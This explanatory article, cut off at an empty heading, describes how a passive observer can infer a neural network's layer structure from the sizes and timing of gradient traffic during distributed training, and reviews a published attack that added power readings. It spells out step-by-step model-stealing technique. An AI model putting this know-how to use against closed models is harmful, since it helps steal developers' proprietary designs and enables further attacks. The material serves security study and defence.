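# Inferring a neural network's architecture from the network traffic of its distributed training

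## What crosses the network when a model is trained on several machines?

A neural network, or model for short, is a program whose behaviour depends on a large collection of numbers, and training adjusts those numbers until the program does its task well. Large models take too long to train on one machine, or do not fit on one, so developers spread the work over several machines, which exchange data over a network throughout training. The amount and timing of this traffic depend on the model's design. A passive observer, meaning someone who records the traffic but does not alter it or take part in the training, may therefore be able to work out part of the design without reading any of the data. This is a side-channel attack, where a side channel is an unintended source of information, such as a message's size, its timing or a machine's power use.

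The observer wants to infer the model's architecture. *Cache Telepathy* (Yan, Fletcher and Torrellas, 2018) includes in the architecture the number of layers, their types and sizes, the connections between them, and the simple function that each layer applies to its output. The architecture does not include the numbers that the model learns in training.

A developer might keep an architecture secret because it largely determines a model's accuracy and speed, and because a good one is expensive to find. Finding one means training many candidate designs on the same data and comparing them, and a competitor who obtains the design skips that search. Knowing the architecture also helps with other attacks. In model extraction, an attacker sends queries to a model and trains a copy on the answers. In membership inference, the attacker trains imitations of a model to learn how it responds to data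 it has seen before, then uses this to infer whether a given record was in its training set. Yan and colleagues point out that the published versions of both attacks assumed the attacker already knew the architecture. Guessing it blindly is hopeless, since they estimate that VGG, an image-recognition model, has more than 10³⁵ candidate architectures. This matters only for closed models, because a developer who releases a model for others to run also reveals its architecture.

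### Layers, parameters and gradients

A model processes its input in layers, each of which transforms an array of numbers and passes the result to the next. In a fully connected layer, every output is a weighted sum of all the inputs plus a constant. The multipliers are called weights and the constants biases, and both are parameters. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 500 outputs has 500,000 weights and 500 biases. Convolutional layers, common in image models, slide small filters across a picture and reuse the same weights at every position, so they do a lot of arithmetic with few parameters. Software usually keeps a layer's weights in one tensor (an array that it handles as a unit) and the biases in another.

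Training repeats the same step over and over. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *PyTorch Distributed*, an account of how the widely used PyTorch framework trains on several machines, divide the step into three parts. In the forward pass the model runs on a batch of examples, and a loss function scores how wrong its outputs are. The backward pass then works back from the loss and computes, for each parameter, how the loss would change if that parameter moved slightly. These values together form the gradient. Finally the software updates the parameters, in the simplest case by the rule

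θ ← θ − ε·g

where θ stands for the parameters, g for the gradient and ε for a small step size.

The rule subtracts entry by entry, so g must have as many entries as θ. The layer with 1,000 inputs and 500 outputs has 500,500 parameters, so its gradient has 500,500 numbers. The batch size doesn't change this. A batch of 32 examples yields 32 gradients, but the software adds them into one gradient of the same size. At four bytes per number, the layer's gradient takes up 2,002,000 bytes at every training step.

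By the same arithmetic, the gradient for a whole model takes up P × s bytes, where P is the number of parameters and s is the number of bytes per gradient value. *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on the traffic of language-model training, works through a model about the size of GPT-2, an early language model. That model has roughly 128 million parameters, so at two bytes per value its gradient is about 256 MB.

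### One step with a parameter server

The simplest way to train on several machines is data parallelism. Each machine, called a worker, holds a full copy of the model and runs the forward and backward passes on its own share of the batch. Each worker computes different gradients because its data are different, and the copies would diverge if each worker applied only its own. So the workers send their gradients over the network to be summed, and every copy receives the same update.

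One arrangement gives the job to a parameter server, a machine to which workers send gradients and from which they fetch updated parameters. Dai, Guo and Wang, in *DNN Architecture Attacks via Network and Power Side Channels*, describe the exchange as it happens in MXNet, another training framework:

1. Push: the worker sends a gradient to the server.
2. Acknowledge: the server confirms that it has arrived.
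3. Pull: the worker requests the updated parameters.
4. Response: the server sends them, after it has combined the workers' gradients and applied the update.

The push and the response are large, while the acknowledgement and the pull request are tiny. Dai and colleagues say in one place that the push carries gradients and in another that it carries parameters, but this makes little difference to the byte count because both have the same number of entries.

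With four workers and a 100 MB gradient, each worker sends 100 MB and receives 100 MB. The server receives 400 MB and sends 400 MB, so its connection soon becomes the bottleneck. Dividing the parameters among several servers spreads the load without removing it. In *Poseidon*, a system for speeding up this kind of training, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2017) estimated the load for AlexNet, an image model with 61.5 million parameters, on eight machines that each also served an eighth of the parameters. Each machine would have to transfer 840 million numbers a second to keep the processors busy. That is more than 26 gigabits per second, well beyond the 1 or 10 gigabits of ordinary Ethernet at the time.

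Traffic is easier to interpret from a worker's network cable when training uses a parameter server. If the worker pushes each tensor separately, each upload is the size of the tensor plus a little overhead.

### The same step with ring allreduce

Allreduce works without a server: every worker contributes an array of the same size, and every worker ends up with the sum. In the simplest version, each worker sends its entire gradient to all the others, so in the example each worker sends 300 MB. Ring allreduce halves that amount. *Communication optimization strategies for distributed deep neural network training* (2020), a survey, credits the Chinese company Baidu with bringing ring allreduce into deep learning.

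The four workers A, B, C and D form a ring in which each sends only to the next, and each splits its gradient into four chunks of 25 MB. In the first round, A sends its chunk 1 to B, which adds its own chunk 1. At the same time, B sends its chunk 2 to C, C sends its chunk 3 to D, and D sends its chunk 4 to A. In the second round, B sends the partial sum of chunk 1 to C, which adds its share. In the third, C sends the new sum to D, which adds the final share. The other chunks travel the same way, so after these three rounds, called the reduce-scatter phase, each worker holds one fully summed chunk.

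The allgather phase then distributes the finished chunks. D sends chunk 1 to A, A forwards it to B, and B forwards it to C, while the other three chunks circulate in the same way. This takes three more rounds, after which every machine has all four finished chunks.

With N workers and a gradient of M bytes, each phase takes N − 1 rounds, and in every round each worker sends one chunk of M/N bytes. Each worker therefore sends

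2(N − 1) × M/N = 2(N − 1)/N × M

bytes. For four workers and 100 MB that is six chunks of 25 MB, or 150 MB each. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying NCCL*, trace the same sequence through Nvidia's communication library. They count 2N − 1 steps, one more than the number of sends, because in the last step a worker only receives.

As N grows, the factor approaches 2, so even in a very large ring a worker with a 100 MB gradient sends just under 200 MB. No allreduce can move less data in total than the ring does. Patarasuk and Yuan derived this lower bound in *Bandwidth Optimal All-reduce Algorithms for Clusters of Workstations* and proposed a ring algorithm that reaches it.

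The amount a worker sends is still proportional to the size of the gradient, but to calculate that size an observer has to know the number of workers and that they form a ring. Communication libraries sometimes arrange workers as a tree instead, in which sums travel up to a root and the result travels back down. Avesani and colleagues show that a tree moves the same total, 2(N − 1) × M bytes, but divides it unevenly. A worker at the edge of the tree sends its gradient once, to its parent, while one in the middle sends data both up and down, so the number of bytes on a worker's cable depends on its position in the tree.

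### Why the last layer's gradient leaves first

Frameworks have each worker start sending its gradient before the backward pass finishes. Otherwise, the network and the processors would take turns sitting idle. The structure of the backward pass makes it possible to calculate and send data at the same time.

The backward pass starts from the loss, at the output end of the model, so it computes the last layer's gradient first. Each layer has its own parameters, so the rest of the pass doesn't change that gradient, and the worker can send it over the network while computing the gradient for the layer before it. Zhang and colleagues call this technique wait-free backpropagation. It helps most in models such as VGG, where the layers near the output account for about 90% of the communication time and the layers near the input for about 90% of the computation, because the long transfers run during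 the long calculations.

Li and colleagues measured how much overlapping communication with computation sped up training on 32 processors in four machines. With Nvidia's library, the speedup was 38.0% for ResNet50, an image model, and 35.2% for BERT, a language model. With Gloo, a slower library, the speedups were 26.8% and 21.5%. Few developers would accept slower training to make their traffic less informative.

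*DeAR* (2023), a scheme for overlapping computation with communication, describes layers' gradients as joining a queue when they become ready and leaving in the same order. The traffic therefore runs from the last layer to the first. In PyTorch this holds only approximately. According to PyTorch's *Distributed Data Parallel* (2026), a design note for version 1.4, the framework uses the reverse of the order in which the model lists its parameters, assuming that gradients become ready in roughly that sequence. All workers have to follow the same order even when the assumption fails, because otherwise they would add together gradients that belong to different parameters.

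Consider a small model with three fully connected layers, which turn 1,000 inputs into 500 values, those into another 500, and those into 10 outputs. Including weights and biases, the layers have 500,500, 250,500 and 5,010 parameters. If the worker sent all the gradients in one stream at the end of the backward pass, an observer would see about 3 MB per step and could infer little more than that the model has some 756,000 parameters. If the worker instead sends each layer's gradient separately while calculating the next, it transmits about 20 kB, then 1 MB, then 2 MB, which are the sizes of the three layers in reverse order. Pauses separate these transmissions where the calculation in between takes long enough. The attack by Dai and colleagues relies on the fact that the software overlaps calculation and communication one layer at a time, which splits the traffic at the boundaries between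 layers.

*NEURON-Fabric* (2026) notes that current software usually merges several tensors' gradients into one message, called a bucket. This removes some of the boundaries between tensors. Developers also often let each worker process several batches and add up the gradients locally before exchanging them, which makes exchanges less frequent but doesn't change their size. In the GPT-2-sized example of Avesani and colleagues, eight workers each process two batches before a single allreduce of 256 MB.

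### Other ways to divide the work

Basic data parallelism requires every worker to hold the whole model, which is impossible for the largest models. Developers therefore combine it with other methods, which send different kinds of data over the network.

Pipeline parallelism gives each machine a consecutive group of layers. The machines send activations, the intermediate results passed between layers, forward along the chain and send the corresponding gradients back. Tensor parallelism splits the arithmetic inside each layer across several processors, which have to combine their partial results several times per layer, so operators usually keep them within one server. In sharded training, each worker stores only part of the parameters and gathers the rest when it needs them. The fullest form of sharding moves about one and a half times as much data as ordinary data parallelism.

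The difference matters to an observer because activations differ in size from a layer's parameters. Their size depends on how many examples the machines process at once, how long each example is and how wide the model's layers are. In the tutorial's example, with 32 text sequences of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words) and 768 numbers per token, each transfer between neighbouring machines in the pipeline is about 50 MB, however many parameters the layers on either side have.

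### What a message gives away

Each message contains gradient values and has a size, a sending time and two endpoints. Encryption hides the values but does little to hide the size, time or endpoints. A gradient of 2,002,000 bytes is still about two million bytes long after encryption, and the worker still sends it when the backward pass has finished with the layer it belongs to. The endpoints suggest how the workers are organised. Workers that all exchange data with one machine probably use a parameter server, while workers that each send to one neighbour and receive from another probably form a ring.

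An observer cannot infer a model's learned values from the sizes and order of the messages. If two developers trained the same architecture with the same software and settings, one on medical scans and the other on holiday photographs of the same dimensions, their machines would send messages of the same sizes in the same order.

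## How can traffic be turned into a list of layers and their sizes?

An observer who records the traffic on a worker's network cable gets a list of packets, each with a time, a direction and a length. To infer the architecture, the observer finds a single training step in the list, splits it into separate transfers and works out how many bytes of gradient each transfer contained. The observer then converts the bytes into a count of gradient values, puts the layers back in the order the model uses them, and solves for their shapes. Dai and colleagues did this with traffic from MXNet. Every stage depends on an assumption about the training software, and a wrong assumption can still produce a plausible architecture.

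### From packets to tensor sizes

The traffic follows the same pattern at every training step. With a parameter server, each cycle includes a gap between the arrival of the last updated parameters and the first push of a new gradient. Dai and colleagues call this gap the silent period and use it to tell one step from the next. Other gaps can look similar, such as when the server pauses to copy parameters into a reply, so they grouped the gaps by length and by the timing of the surrounding traffic, and kept the group that varied least. This assumes that every step involves the same work and takes about the same time.

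The length of a training step alone reveals little about the model. In one set of measurements, a step took 27.9 seconds for ZFNet, an image model, and 14.6 seconds for the larger, 16-layer VGG-16, although the two were trained on different collections of images.

Dai and colleagues split a step into transfers by looking for small packets. They couldn't split it at the pauses, because a trace could contain some 15,000 gaps of less than 20 milliseconds, too short to identify as boundaries. They started with the pull request that follows each pushed tensor. The request has a payload (the part of a packet that isn't addressing information) of 34 bytes, or 100 bytes when the messaging software combines several small messages.

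Sometimes the software attaches the request to the gradient itself, and this marker disappears. The attack then uses runs of packets with no payload, which the worker sends between transfers. Longer runs separated layers, and shorter runs separated the weights from the biases within a layer. The empty packets are probably acknowledgements of parameters that the worker is downloading, which would explain why larger layers produced longer runs. Such runs also occur in the middle of a transfer. The last packet of a message usually isn't full, so the attack ignores any run that follows a full packet.

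All of this requires the software to send each tensor as a separate message. MXNet reliably does so only for about the first two training steps. After that it may group several layers together, so the observer has to be recording when training starts.

The next step is to subtract the bytes that aren't tensor data. A packet on ordinary Ethernet holds up to 1,500 bytes, of which at least 40 are headers. A tensor of 294,912 bytes therefore needs 202 packets, and an observer who adds up the packet lengths counts 8,080 bytes too many, or 2.7%. These headers are easy to subtract because their length is known. The labels that the training software wraps around each tensor are harder to remove, because their length depends on the software and its version. A few dozen extra bytes make little difference to the measured size of a large tensor but can badly distort that of a small one. In one case,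 Dai and colleagues measured 105 bytes for a 64-byte tensor.

Lost packets also inflate the count, because the sender transmits them again. Dai and colleagues don't discuss this problem. TCP, the protocol that carries this traffic, numbers the bytes in each connection, so an observer who can read those numbers can discard the duplicates. An observer who has only totals can take the smallest total from many steps, since retransmissions never reduce the count. In MXNet, however, there may be only two usable steps.

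The observer then divides by the number of bytes per value. The developer chooses the number format in software, and 64-bit processors routinely train models with four-byte or two-byte numbers. Dai and colleagues instead allow for four or eight bytes and say the choice typically follows the processor. The observer has to guess the format and check whether the resulting shapes make sense.

Finally, the observer reverses the list, assuming that the last layer's gradient was sent first. A layer's two tensors may arrive in either order, but the weight tensor is usually the larger one.

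### From tensor sizes to layer shapes

Let W be the number of weights in a layer and B the number of biases. For a fully connected layer with n_in inputs and n_out outputs,

W = n_in × n_out and B = n_out.

B therefore gives the number of outputs, and W/B the number of inputs.

A convolutional layer treats a picture as a stack of channels. A colour photograph has three, for red, green and blue. Each filter is k numbers wide and k high, extends through all the input channels, and produces one output channel. With C_in input channels and C_out filters,

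W = C_in × C_out × k² and B = C_out.

If the layers form a simple chain, C_in is the number of filters in the previous convolutional layer. The observer can then solve for the rest:

C_out = B and k = √(W / (C_in × C_out)).

Suppose a layer has 64 filters and the two tensors that follow it measure 512 and 294,912 bytes. At four bytes per number, the smaller tensor has 128 biases, so the new layer has 128 filters. The larger has 73,728 weights, and

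k² = 73,728 / (64 × 128) = 9.

The filters are therefore 3 × 3. *VGGNet* (2014), a summary of the model, lists these counts for the third convolutional layer of VGG-16.

It is reassuring that the answer is a perfect square, because a wrong assumption would often give something else. If the observer assumes two-byte numbers throughout, the previous layer appears to have 128 filters, the new one 256 filters and 147,456 weights, and

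k² = 147,456 / (128 × 256) = 4.5.

No whole-number filter width has a square of 4.5, so the observer knows that something is wrong. If the observer overcounts every tensor by a factor of c, W comes out c times too large and C_in × C_out comes out c² times too large, so k² comes out c times too small. This check always catches an error of a factor of two in either direction, because no square of a whole number is twice another. It can miss a factor of four. If the numbers take two bytes each and the observer assumes eight, every 3 × 3 filter looks like a 6 × 6 filter, in a layer with a quarter as many filters.

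The check also misses a wrong number size at the first layer, where C_in comes from the data and not from a previous layer's biases. The first layer of VGG-16 has 1,728 weights and 64 biases, and its input images have three colour channels. If the observer correctly assumes four bytes per number, k² = 1,728 / (3 × 64) = 9. If the observer assumes two bytes, k² = 3,456 / (3 × 128), which is also 9, because the we
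ight and bias counts both double while the number of channels stays the same. The observer gets the right filter width but twice the right number of filters, and finds the mistake only at the second layer, where k² comes out as 4.5.

Fully connected models behave in the same way. In the small three-layer model described earlier, the first layer has 1,000 inputs and 500 outputs, and the second has 500 inputs and 500 outputs. If the observer assumes two-byte numbers where the software used four-byte ones, the first layer still appears to have 1,000 inputs, but it now appears to have 1,000 outputs as well. The second layer still appears to take only 500 inputs, which doesn't match the first layer's outputs, so the observer can tell that the assumption was wrong.

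Putting the layers in the wrong order can also make the calculation fail. The fourth convolutional layer of VGG-16 also has 128 filters. An observer who forgot to reverse the list would treat it as the layer before the third and calculate 73,728 / (128 × 128), which is again 4.5. When the check fails, the observer therefore knows that an assumption is wrong but not which one.

Sometimes the software uses a less common kind of layer. The documentation for PyTorch's *Conv2d*, its standard convolutional layer, describes an option that divides the channels into g groups and connects each filter only to the channels in its own group. The layer then has C_in × C_out × k² / g weights. If each filter connects to a single channel, a 3 × 3 layer with 64 channels has only 576 weights, and the ordinary formula gives k² = 0.14 instead of 9. Filters also don't have to be square. Yan and colleagues point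 out that their attack can't distinguish a 2 × 4 filter from a 1 × 8 filter, and the two also have the same number of weights, but they add that filters in modern models are nearly always square.

### How a small error spreads

In the worked example, the biases take up only 512 of the layer's 295,424 bytes, but the observer uses their size, B, to work out the number of filters, C_out. If the observer overestimates B by 10%, C_out is 10% too high and k² is about 9% too low. C_out is also the next layer's C_in, so the next layer's k² is about 9% too low as well, even if the observer measures that layer's tensors perfectly.

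Dai and colleagues measured one tensor at 105 bytes, which was 41 bytes too many. If the same error were added to the 512 bytes, the layer would appear to have about 138 filters, and k would come out as 2.9, which still rounds to 3. An error of 41 bytes would change the measured size of the weight tensor by only 0.01%.

Rounding corrects larger percentage errors for small filters than for large ones. The observer would have to overestimate the number of filters by 44% before a 3 × 3 filter rounded to 2 × 2, but an overestimate of 10% is enough to round an 11 × 11 filter to 10 × 10. In the version of AlexNet that Dai and colleagues attacked, the first layer has 64 filters of 11 × 11. An extra 41 bytes would make its bias tensor appear 16% too large and, for colour images, give k = 10.2.

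Their reconstruction did have a filter width of 10 in that layer, but they don't explain the error. It also had 3 × 3 filters in the second layer instead of the actual 5 × 5, which a few surplus bytes cannot account for. Rounding would produce this second error only if the observer overestimated C_in × C_out by a factor of more than two or measured less than half of the weight tensor.

The reconstruction nevertheless had the right number of filters in both layers, 64 and 192. Dai and colleagues suggest correcting tensor sizes to fit convention, since designers often choose multiples of 64. The value of k can depend on whether this correction is made before or after solving for it. If an observer estimates 74 filters in AlexNet's first layer, correcting this to 64 first gives a k of 11, while solving for k first gives 10.

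The convention can also make an accurate measurement wrong. A classifier's last layer has one output for each category, so its size depends on the task and may not follow the convention. In another of their reconstructions, an output layer with 1,000 outputs became one with 1,024.

A safer correction uses the weight tensor, which the observer can measure much more precisely. In the worked example, C_out × k² must equal 73,728 / 64, or 1,152. Both unknowns are whole numbers, which leaves only eight possibilities:

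| Filter width k | Number of filters C_out |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,152 |
| 2 | 288 |
| 3 | 128 |
| 4 | 72 |
| 6 | 32 |
| 8 | 18 |
| 12 | 8 |
| 24 | 2 |

Only one of these is close to the estimate of 138 filters. If the observer also assumes that filter widths are odd, as they usually are, only two possibilities remain, and one of them, 1,152, is far from the estimate.

Maia, Xiao and colleagues applied this kind of correction to whole models in *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?* They measured the magnetic field around a graphics processor's power cable and used it to estimate each layer's shape separately. The estimates were noisy and often contradicted one another. The researchers then searched for the whole-number layer dimensions that satisfied consistency rules and had the smallest total squared difference from the estimates. Each layer's output had to fit the next layer's input,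 the first layer had to fit the known size of the data, and filter widths had to be odd. Network traffic provides different measurements, but the same rules apply to the model being trained.

Whole-number arithmetic can even make up for a missing boundary. If a layer's weights and biases arrive as one message, the observer in the worked example sees 73,856 numbers and has to solve

C_out × (64k² + 1) = 73,856.

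The only solution is 128 filters of 3 × 3, but 72 filters of 4 × 4 would come to 73,800 numbers, a difference of 224 bytes. An observer who forgot to subtract a few headers could easily choose the wrong layer shape.

Dai and colleagues assume that every layer has biases, because biases add little overhead and help accuracy, but this doesn't always hold. PyTorch lets developers switch biases off, and many image models omit them from convolutional layers because the normalisation layer that follows shifts each channel anyway. The normalisation layer has two parameters per channel, usually stored in two tensors of length C_out, so an observer who recognises these tensors can still get the number of filters from their length.

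Without any such tensors, the ambiguity carries over from layer to layer. The first two layers of VGG-16 have 1,728 and 36,864 weights. Even if the observer knows that the images have three channels and that filter widths are odd, those two counts fit three designs. The real one has 64 filters of 3 × 3 in both layers. Another has 64 filters of 3 × 3 followed by 576 of 1 × 1, and the third has 576 filters of 1 × 1 followed by 64 of 1 × 1.

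### What the sizes leave open

Workers exchange gradients only for parameters, so the sizes don't reveal parts of the design that have no parameters. These parts include activation functions, the simple functions that layers apply to their outputs. Two common ones are ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and the sigmoid, which maps every number into the range from 0 to 1. Dropout, which randomly sets some values to zero during training, also has no parameters.

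Pooling layers shrink a picture, typically by keeping the largest value in each 2 × 2 square. They have no parameters because they compute a fixed function of their input, according to Stanford course notes on convolutional networks.

Stride and padding belong to layers that do have parameters, but they don't affect how many. The stride is the distance a filter moves between positions, and the padding is the border of extra values, usually zeros, that the software adds around the picture. For a picture X values wide, padding P and stride S, the output width is

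X′ = (X − k + 2P) / S + 1,

rounded down if necessary. Neither P nor S appears in the equation for W. Lecture slides from Georgia Tech give the example of ten 5 × 5 filters on a 32 × 32 colour picture, with a stride of 1 and padding of 2. The layer has 760 parameters, including the biases. Changing the stride to 2 would shrink the output from 32 × 32 to 16 × 16, but the layer would still have 760 parameters.

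Yan and colleagues could learn more about these settings because they attacked a model through a processor's cache, which revealed the dimensions of the matrices it multiplied. Those dimensions depend on the size of the picture at each layer, so the researchers could work out the padding and see where the picture shrank, but they could not tell whether a pooling layer or a stride greater than 1 had shrunk it.

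Parameter sizes sometimes reveal how much the picture shrinks overall. The first fully connected layer of VGG-16 has 102,760,448 weights and 4,096 biases, so it has 102,760,448 / 4,096 = 25,088 inputs. The last convolutional layer has 512 filters, and 25,088 / 512 = 49, so the picture is 7 × 7 by that point. If the observer knows that the original pictures were 224 × 224, they can work out that the width shrank by a factor of 32, which suggests that the model halves the picture's width five times.

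The sizes don't show where the halvings happen. With 13 convolutional layers and at most one halving per layer, there are 1,287 possible arrangements, or 41,184 if each halving could come from either a pooling layer or a stride of 2. Many newer models average each channel down to one value before the final layer, which removes this clue.

To estimate how many designs remain, Dai and colleagues multiply the plausible strides by the plausible paddings for every convolutional layer. They suggest strides of 1 to 4 and paddings of 0 to 2, which gives twelve combinations per layer. For the 13 convolutional layers of VGG-16, that is 12¹³, or about 10¹⁴ designs, before considering pooling. They note that many combinations are impossible for a given picture size. If the observer instead assumes that every layer has a stride of 1 and just enough padding to preserve the picture's size, only one combination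 remains. The Stanford notes recommend these settings, so knowing common practice helps the observer more here than the traffic does.

Skip connections can't be inferred from gradient sizes. They add one layer's output to that of a later layer, and the addition has no parameters, so a chain of layers has the same gradient sizes with or without them.

Some skip connections contain a layer that adjusts the number of channels so that the two outputs match. These layers can break the square check. In ResNet-50, the first such connection has a 1 × 1 layer that turns 64 channels into 256. If its tensor follows that of a layer with 256 filters, an observer who assumes a simple chain calculates k² = 16,384 / (256 × 256) = 0.25, which is impossible because k must be a whole number. Yan and colleagues used a similar contradiction to show that two neighbouring layers in their list were not directly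 connected. They located the additions by timing, since each one lengthened the pause between matrix multiplications. Dai and colleagues limit their method to models whose layers form a single chain.

The sizes may not reveal a layer's type. The Stanford notes show that the fully connected layer of VGG-16 with 25,088 inputs performs the same calculation as a convolutional layer with 4,096 filters of 7 × 7. The formula gives k² = 102,760,448 / (512 × 4,096) = 49, so the layer passes the square check as a convolutional layer. Raschka, who writes textbooks on machine learning, gives a smaller example in which a fully connected layer with four inputs and two outputs is equivalent to two 2 × 2 filters on a 2 × 2 picture, because each filter covers the whole picture. Both have eight weights and two biases.

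Layers with equal sizes can do very different things, though mistaking one type for the other is harmless when the two are equivalent. A convolutional layer with 128 input channels and 128 filters of 3 × 3 has 147,456 weights and 128 biases, as does a fully connected layer with 1,152 inputs and 128 outputs. The convolutional layer does far more arithmetic because it reuses its weights across the image. Dai and colleagues built pairs of layers with the same parameter counts and found that the convolutional ones took roughly 200 to 600 times as long to run. They used this difference, along with the worker's power consumption, to identify layer types, which an observer could not have done from the tensor sizes alone.

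Other side-channel attacks face the same kind of ambiguity. Weerasena and Mishra (2023), in *Revealing CNN Architectures via Side-Channel Analysis in Dataflow-based Inference Accelerators*, note that different layer structures can produce the same measurements. An earlier attack based on memory accesses, for example, left 24 possible structures for AlexNet. They narrowed the options by also measuring how a specialised chip reuses data while it runs the model. Gradient sizes don't contain this information about computation.

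### Recognising a known model

An observer who suspects that the developer is training a published model can avoid most of these difficulties by comparing the sizes in the traffic with that model's. VGG-16 has 16 weight tensors and 16 bias tensors, and an unrelated model is unlikely to have the same 32 sizes in the same order. After finding a match, the observer can use the published design to fill in the activation functions, pooling layers, strides and everything else the traffic doesn't show. However, the developer may have changed some of these without changing the sizes.

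Matching can also tolerate larger errors, because the observer only has to decide which candidate is closest. Sometimes the total gradient size is enough to tell candidates apart. At four bytes per number, the gradient of VGG-16 is about 552 MB and that of AlexNet about 246 MB, so even an error of 20% would not confuse them. The number format still matters, because with two-byte numbers the gradient of VGG-16 is 276 MB, only 12% more than AlexNet's at four bytes.

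Some attacks match a model to a list of known models instead of measuring its individual layers. *InferNet* (2023) describes a method that identifies a model's family and its variant within that family from coarse records of a graphics processor's activity. *Fingerprinting Deep Learning Models via Network Traffic Patterns in Federated Learning* (2025) considers training in which separate devices keep their own data and send model updates to a server. The sizes, directions and timing of the encrypted packets they exchange may be informative. Matching cannot describe a new architecture, however. If a company has designed its own, the closest match may have the wrong number of layers, and the observer has to go back to solving for the layers' shapes.

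## How well did layer-by-layer recovery work when it was tried on a parameter server?

Dai and colleagues tested their attack on 20 models, using three desktop computers, and presented it at the security conference SecureComm in October 2023. The attack measured large tensors almost perfectly but small ones badly. Small tensors matter because they are often the biases, which an observer uses to work out how many filters or outputs a layer has. To identify layer types and activation functions, the attack also needed readings of a worker's power consumption.

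### The experiment

Two of the computers acted as workers, and the third was the parameter server. All three had ordinary Intel processors and 16 GB of memory, and a 1 Gbps network connected them. The models trained on these processors, without graphics cards, in MXNet 1.6.0. To check their estimates, Dai and colleagues logged the true size of each tensor inside MXNet as the software sent it. They averaged their results over three runs.

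Most of the models were image classifiers, ranging from three versions of LeNet, an early and very small model, to seven versions of VGG. One model, MLP-1, was designed by the researchers themselves and has ten fully connected layers. They trained VGG on CIFAR-10, whose pictures are only 32 pixels wide. Their VGG-16 must have been a reduced version, because the largest tensor in the experiment was about 151 MB, whereas VGG-16 for 224 × 224 pictures has a weight tensor of 411 MB.

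The researchers assumed that the attacker could record the training traffic, pick out the right machine and run a program on the same computer as a worker. They didn't test whether an attacker could do these things.

### Finding the steps and the layers

The attack first looks for the silent period between training steps. A worker sends one stream of traffic to the server and receives another, and a true silent period must appear as a gap in both. Dai and colleagues therefore compared the timing of gaps in the two streams before sorting the gaps into groups as described earlier. They increased the number of groups until adding another no longer made the groups much tighter, usually at two or three.

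To check that the silent period recurs regularly, the researchers applied a Fourier transform, which finds repeating cycles in a signal, to recordings of seven models. Each recording covered tens or hundreds of steps. The cycles ranged from 0.08 seconds for LeNet-5 to 31.6 seconds for AlexNet. The researchers describe cycle length as roughly proportional to a model's size when the training data are the same, but cycle length seems to depend more on the amount of arithmetic. The two convolutional layers that VGG-13 adds to VGG-11 contain fewer than 200,000 parameters, yet VGG-13's steps took 24% longer.

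The tensor sizes come from the first two steps alone because of how MXNet schedules its work. By default, MXNet divides the training calculation into groups of up to 15 operations and runs each group as a unit, according to Apache MXNet's *Environment Variables*, a list of the framework's settings. A layer's activation function counts as a separate operation, so one group can contain several layers. Dai and colleagues found that the traffic follows these groups after a warm-up of about two steps.

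An observer therefore has to record long enough to recognise the cycle, then go back to the start of the recording to measure the layers. If the observer misses the start of the job, waiting longer won't help, although restarting the job would presumably repeat the warm-up.

Some independent evidence suggests that MXNet exchanges layers one at a time. The University of Toronto's *Tools* describes a profiler for an earlier version, MXNet 1.1.0, that displays a separate transfer for each layer of VGG-19. The profiler measures transfers from inside the software, so it doesn't show that an outsider could tell them apart.

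Within the two usable steps, the attack finds the boundaries from the pull requests and runs of empty packets described earlier. The shortest run between two layers was two packets, and the run between a layer's weights and its biases has to be even shorter, which leaves little room for error in the smallest layers. Dai and colleagues don't report how often the attack placed a boundary correctly, but all three reconstructions they print have the right number of layers.

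### What the power readings added

Intel processors have counters that add up the energy their cores and memory use, and Linux let ordinary programs read these counters. Dai and colleagues read them every 50 microseconds. The shortest layer took about 70 microseconds to run, so they got at least one reading for every layer.

They used the power readings to find the exact start and end of the forward pass, which the silent period gives only approximately. The silent period starts late because a worker begins the forward pass as soon as it has the first layer's parameters, while it is still downloading the rest. The silent period also ends late, because the worker begins the backward pass before it has any gradient to send. Power consumption rises when the forward pass begins, and the memory's consumption jumps again when the backward pass begins.

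Memory power also peaks each time MXNet loads the next layer, so the peaks divide the forward pass into layers. For MLP-1, the layer boundaries estimated from the peaks were off by 2.45 milliseconds on average, or about 1.5% of a layer's duration. Counting the peaks is a second way to count the layers, and it doesn't use the traffic.

The researchers next trained several classifiers to tell convolutional layers from fully connected ones, using about 84,000 segments of the power recordings, each covering one layer. The best, a decision tree, was right 97.7% of the time in cross-validation, which repeatedly holds back part of the data for testing. But recordings of the same layer could end up in both the training and the test data, which makes the task easier.

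In a harder test, on five models that were not in its training data, the decision tree classified 99.8% of segments correctly. Always answering "convolutional" would have scored 96.9%, because that share of the segments came from convolutional layers. The tree also identified 97.4% of the fully connected segments, which is a more informative result.

The attack identifies activation functions by detecting a burst of processor activity between layers and comparing its energy with what each function would need for a layer of that size, which comes from the traffic. This worked poorly on VGG, where the activation function, ReLU, sometimes lasted only two power readings. Dai and colleagues say that the attack labelled many of VGG's functions "unknown", but elsewhere say that they fully recovered those of VGG-16.

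Without the power readings, an observer would still know the number of layers and the sizes and order of the tensors, but would have to guess the layer types and activation functions from common practice.

### How accurate were the tensor sizes?

Dai and colleagues compared the sizes they recovered with the logged ones and averaged the errors within four ranges:

| True size | Average error as a fraction of the true size |
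|---|---|
| Up to 500 bytes | 0.704 |
| 500 bytes to 50.3 MB | 0.0148 |
| 50.3 to 100.7 MB | 0.0000006 |
| 100.7 to 151.0 MB | 0.0000003 |

An error of the same few dozen bytes could account for both the 70% average error for small tensors and the error of less than one part in a million for large ones. In the two largest ranges, the errors amount to between 30 and 60 bytes. The LeNet-4 tensor mentioned earlier was measured at 105 bytes instead of 64, which is 41 bytes too large. An extra 41 bytes would be a 70% error in a tensor of 58 bytes and a 1.5% error in one of about 2,800 bytes.

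The attack may therefore have failed to subtract a short label that MXNet adds to each message. If so, an attacker could train a known model with the same version of MXNet, measure the surplus and subtract it from later measurements. This might not remove the whole error, because the surplus seems to have varied. AlexNet's last layer had 100 outputs and so 400 bytes of biases, but the reconstruction has 121, which corresponds to 484 bytes, a surplus of 84.

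The errors affect biases most. At four bytes per number, any layer with up to 125 outputs has a bias tensor of 500 bytes or less. AlexNet's first layer, with 64 filters, is one example.

The averages may also hide errors in the biases of larger layers. The researchers define the error over a layer's combined weights and biases, although they then group the results by tensor size. AlexNet's second layer has 768 bytes of biases and 1,228,800 bytes of weights. If the attack overestimated the biases by 10%, the layer's total would change by only 0.006%, and if it mistook some of the weights for biases, the total wouldn't change.

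### The reconstructed models

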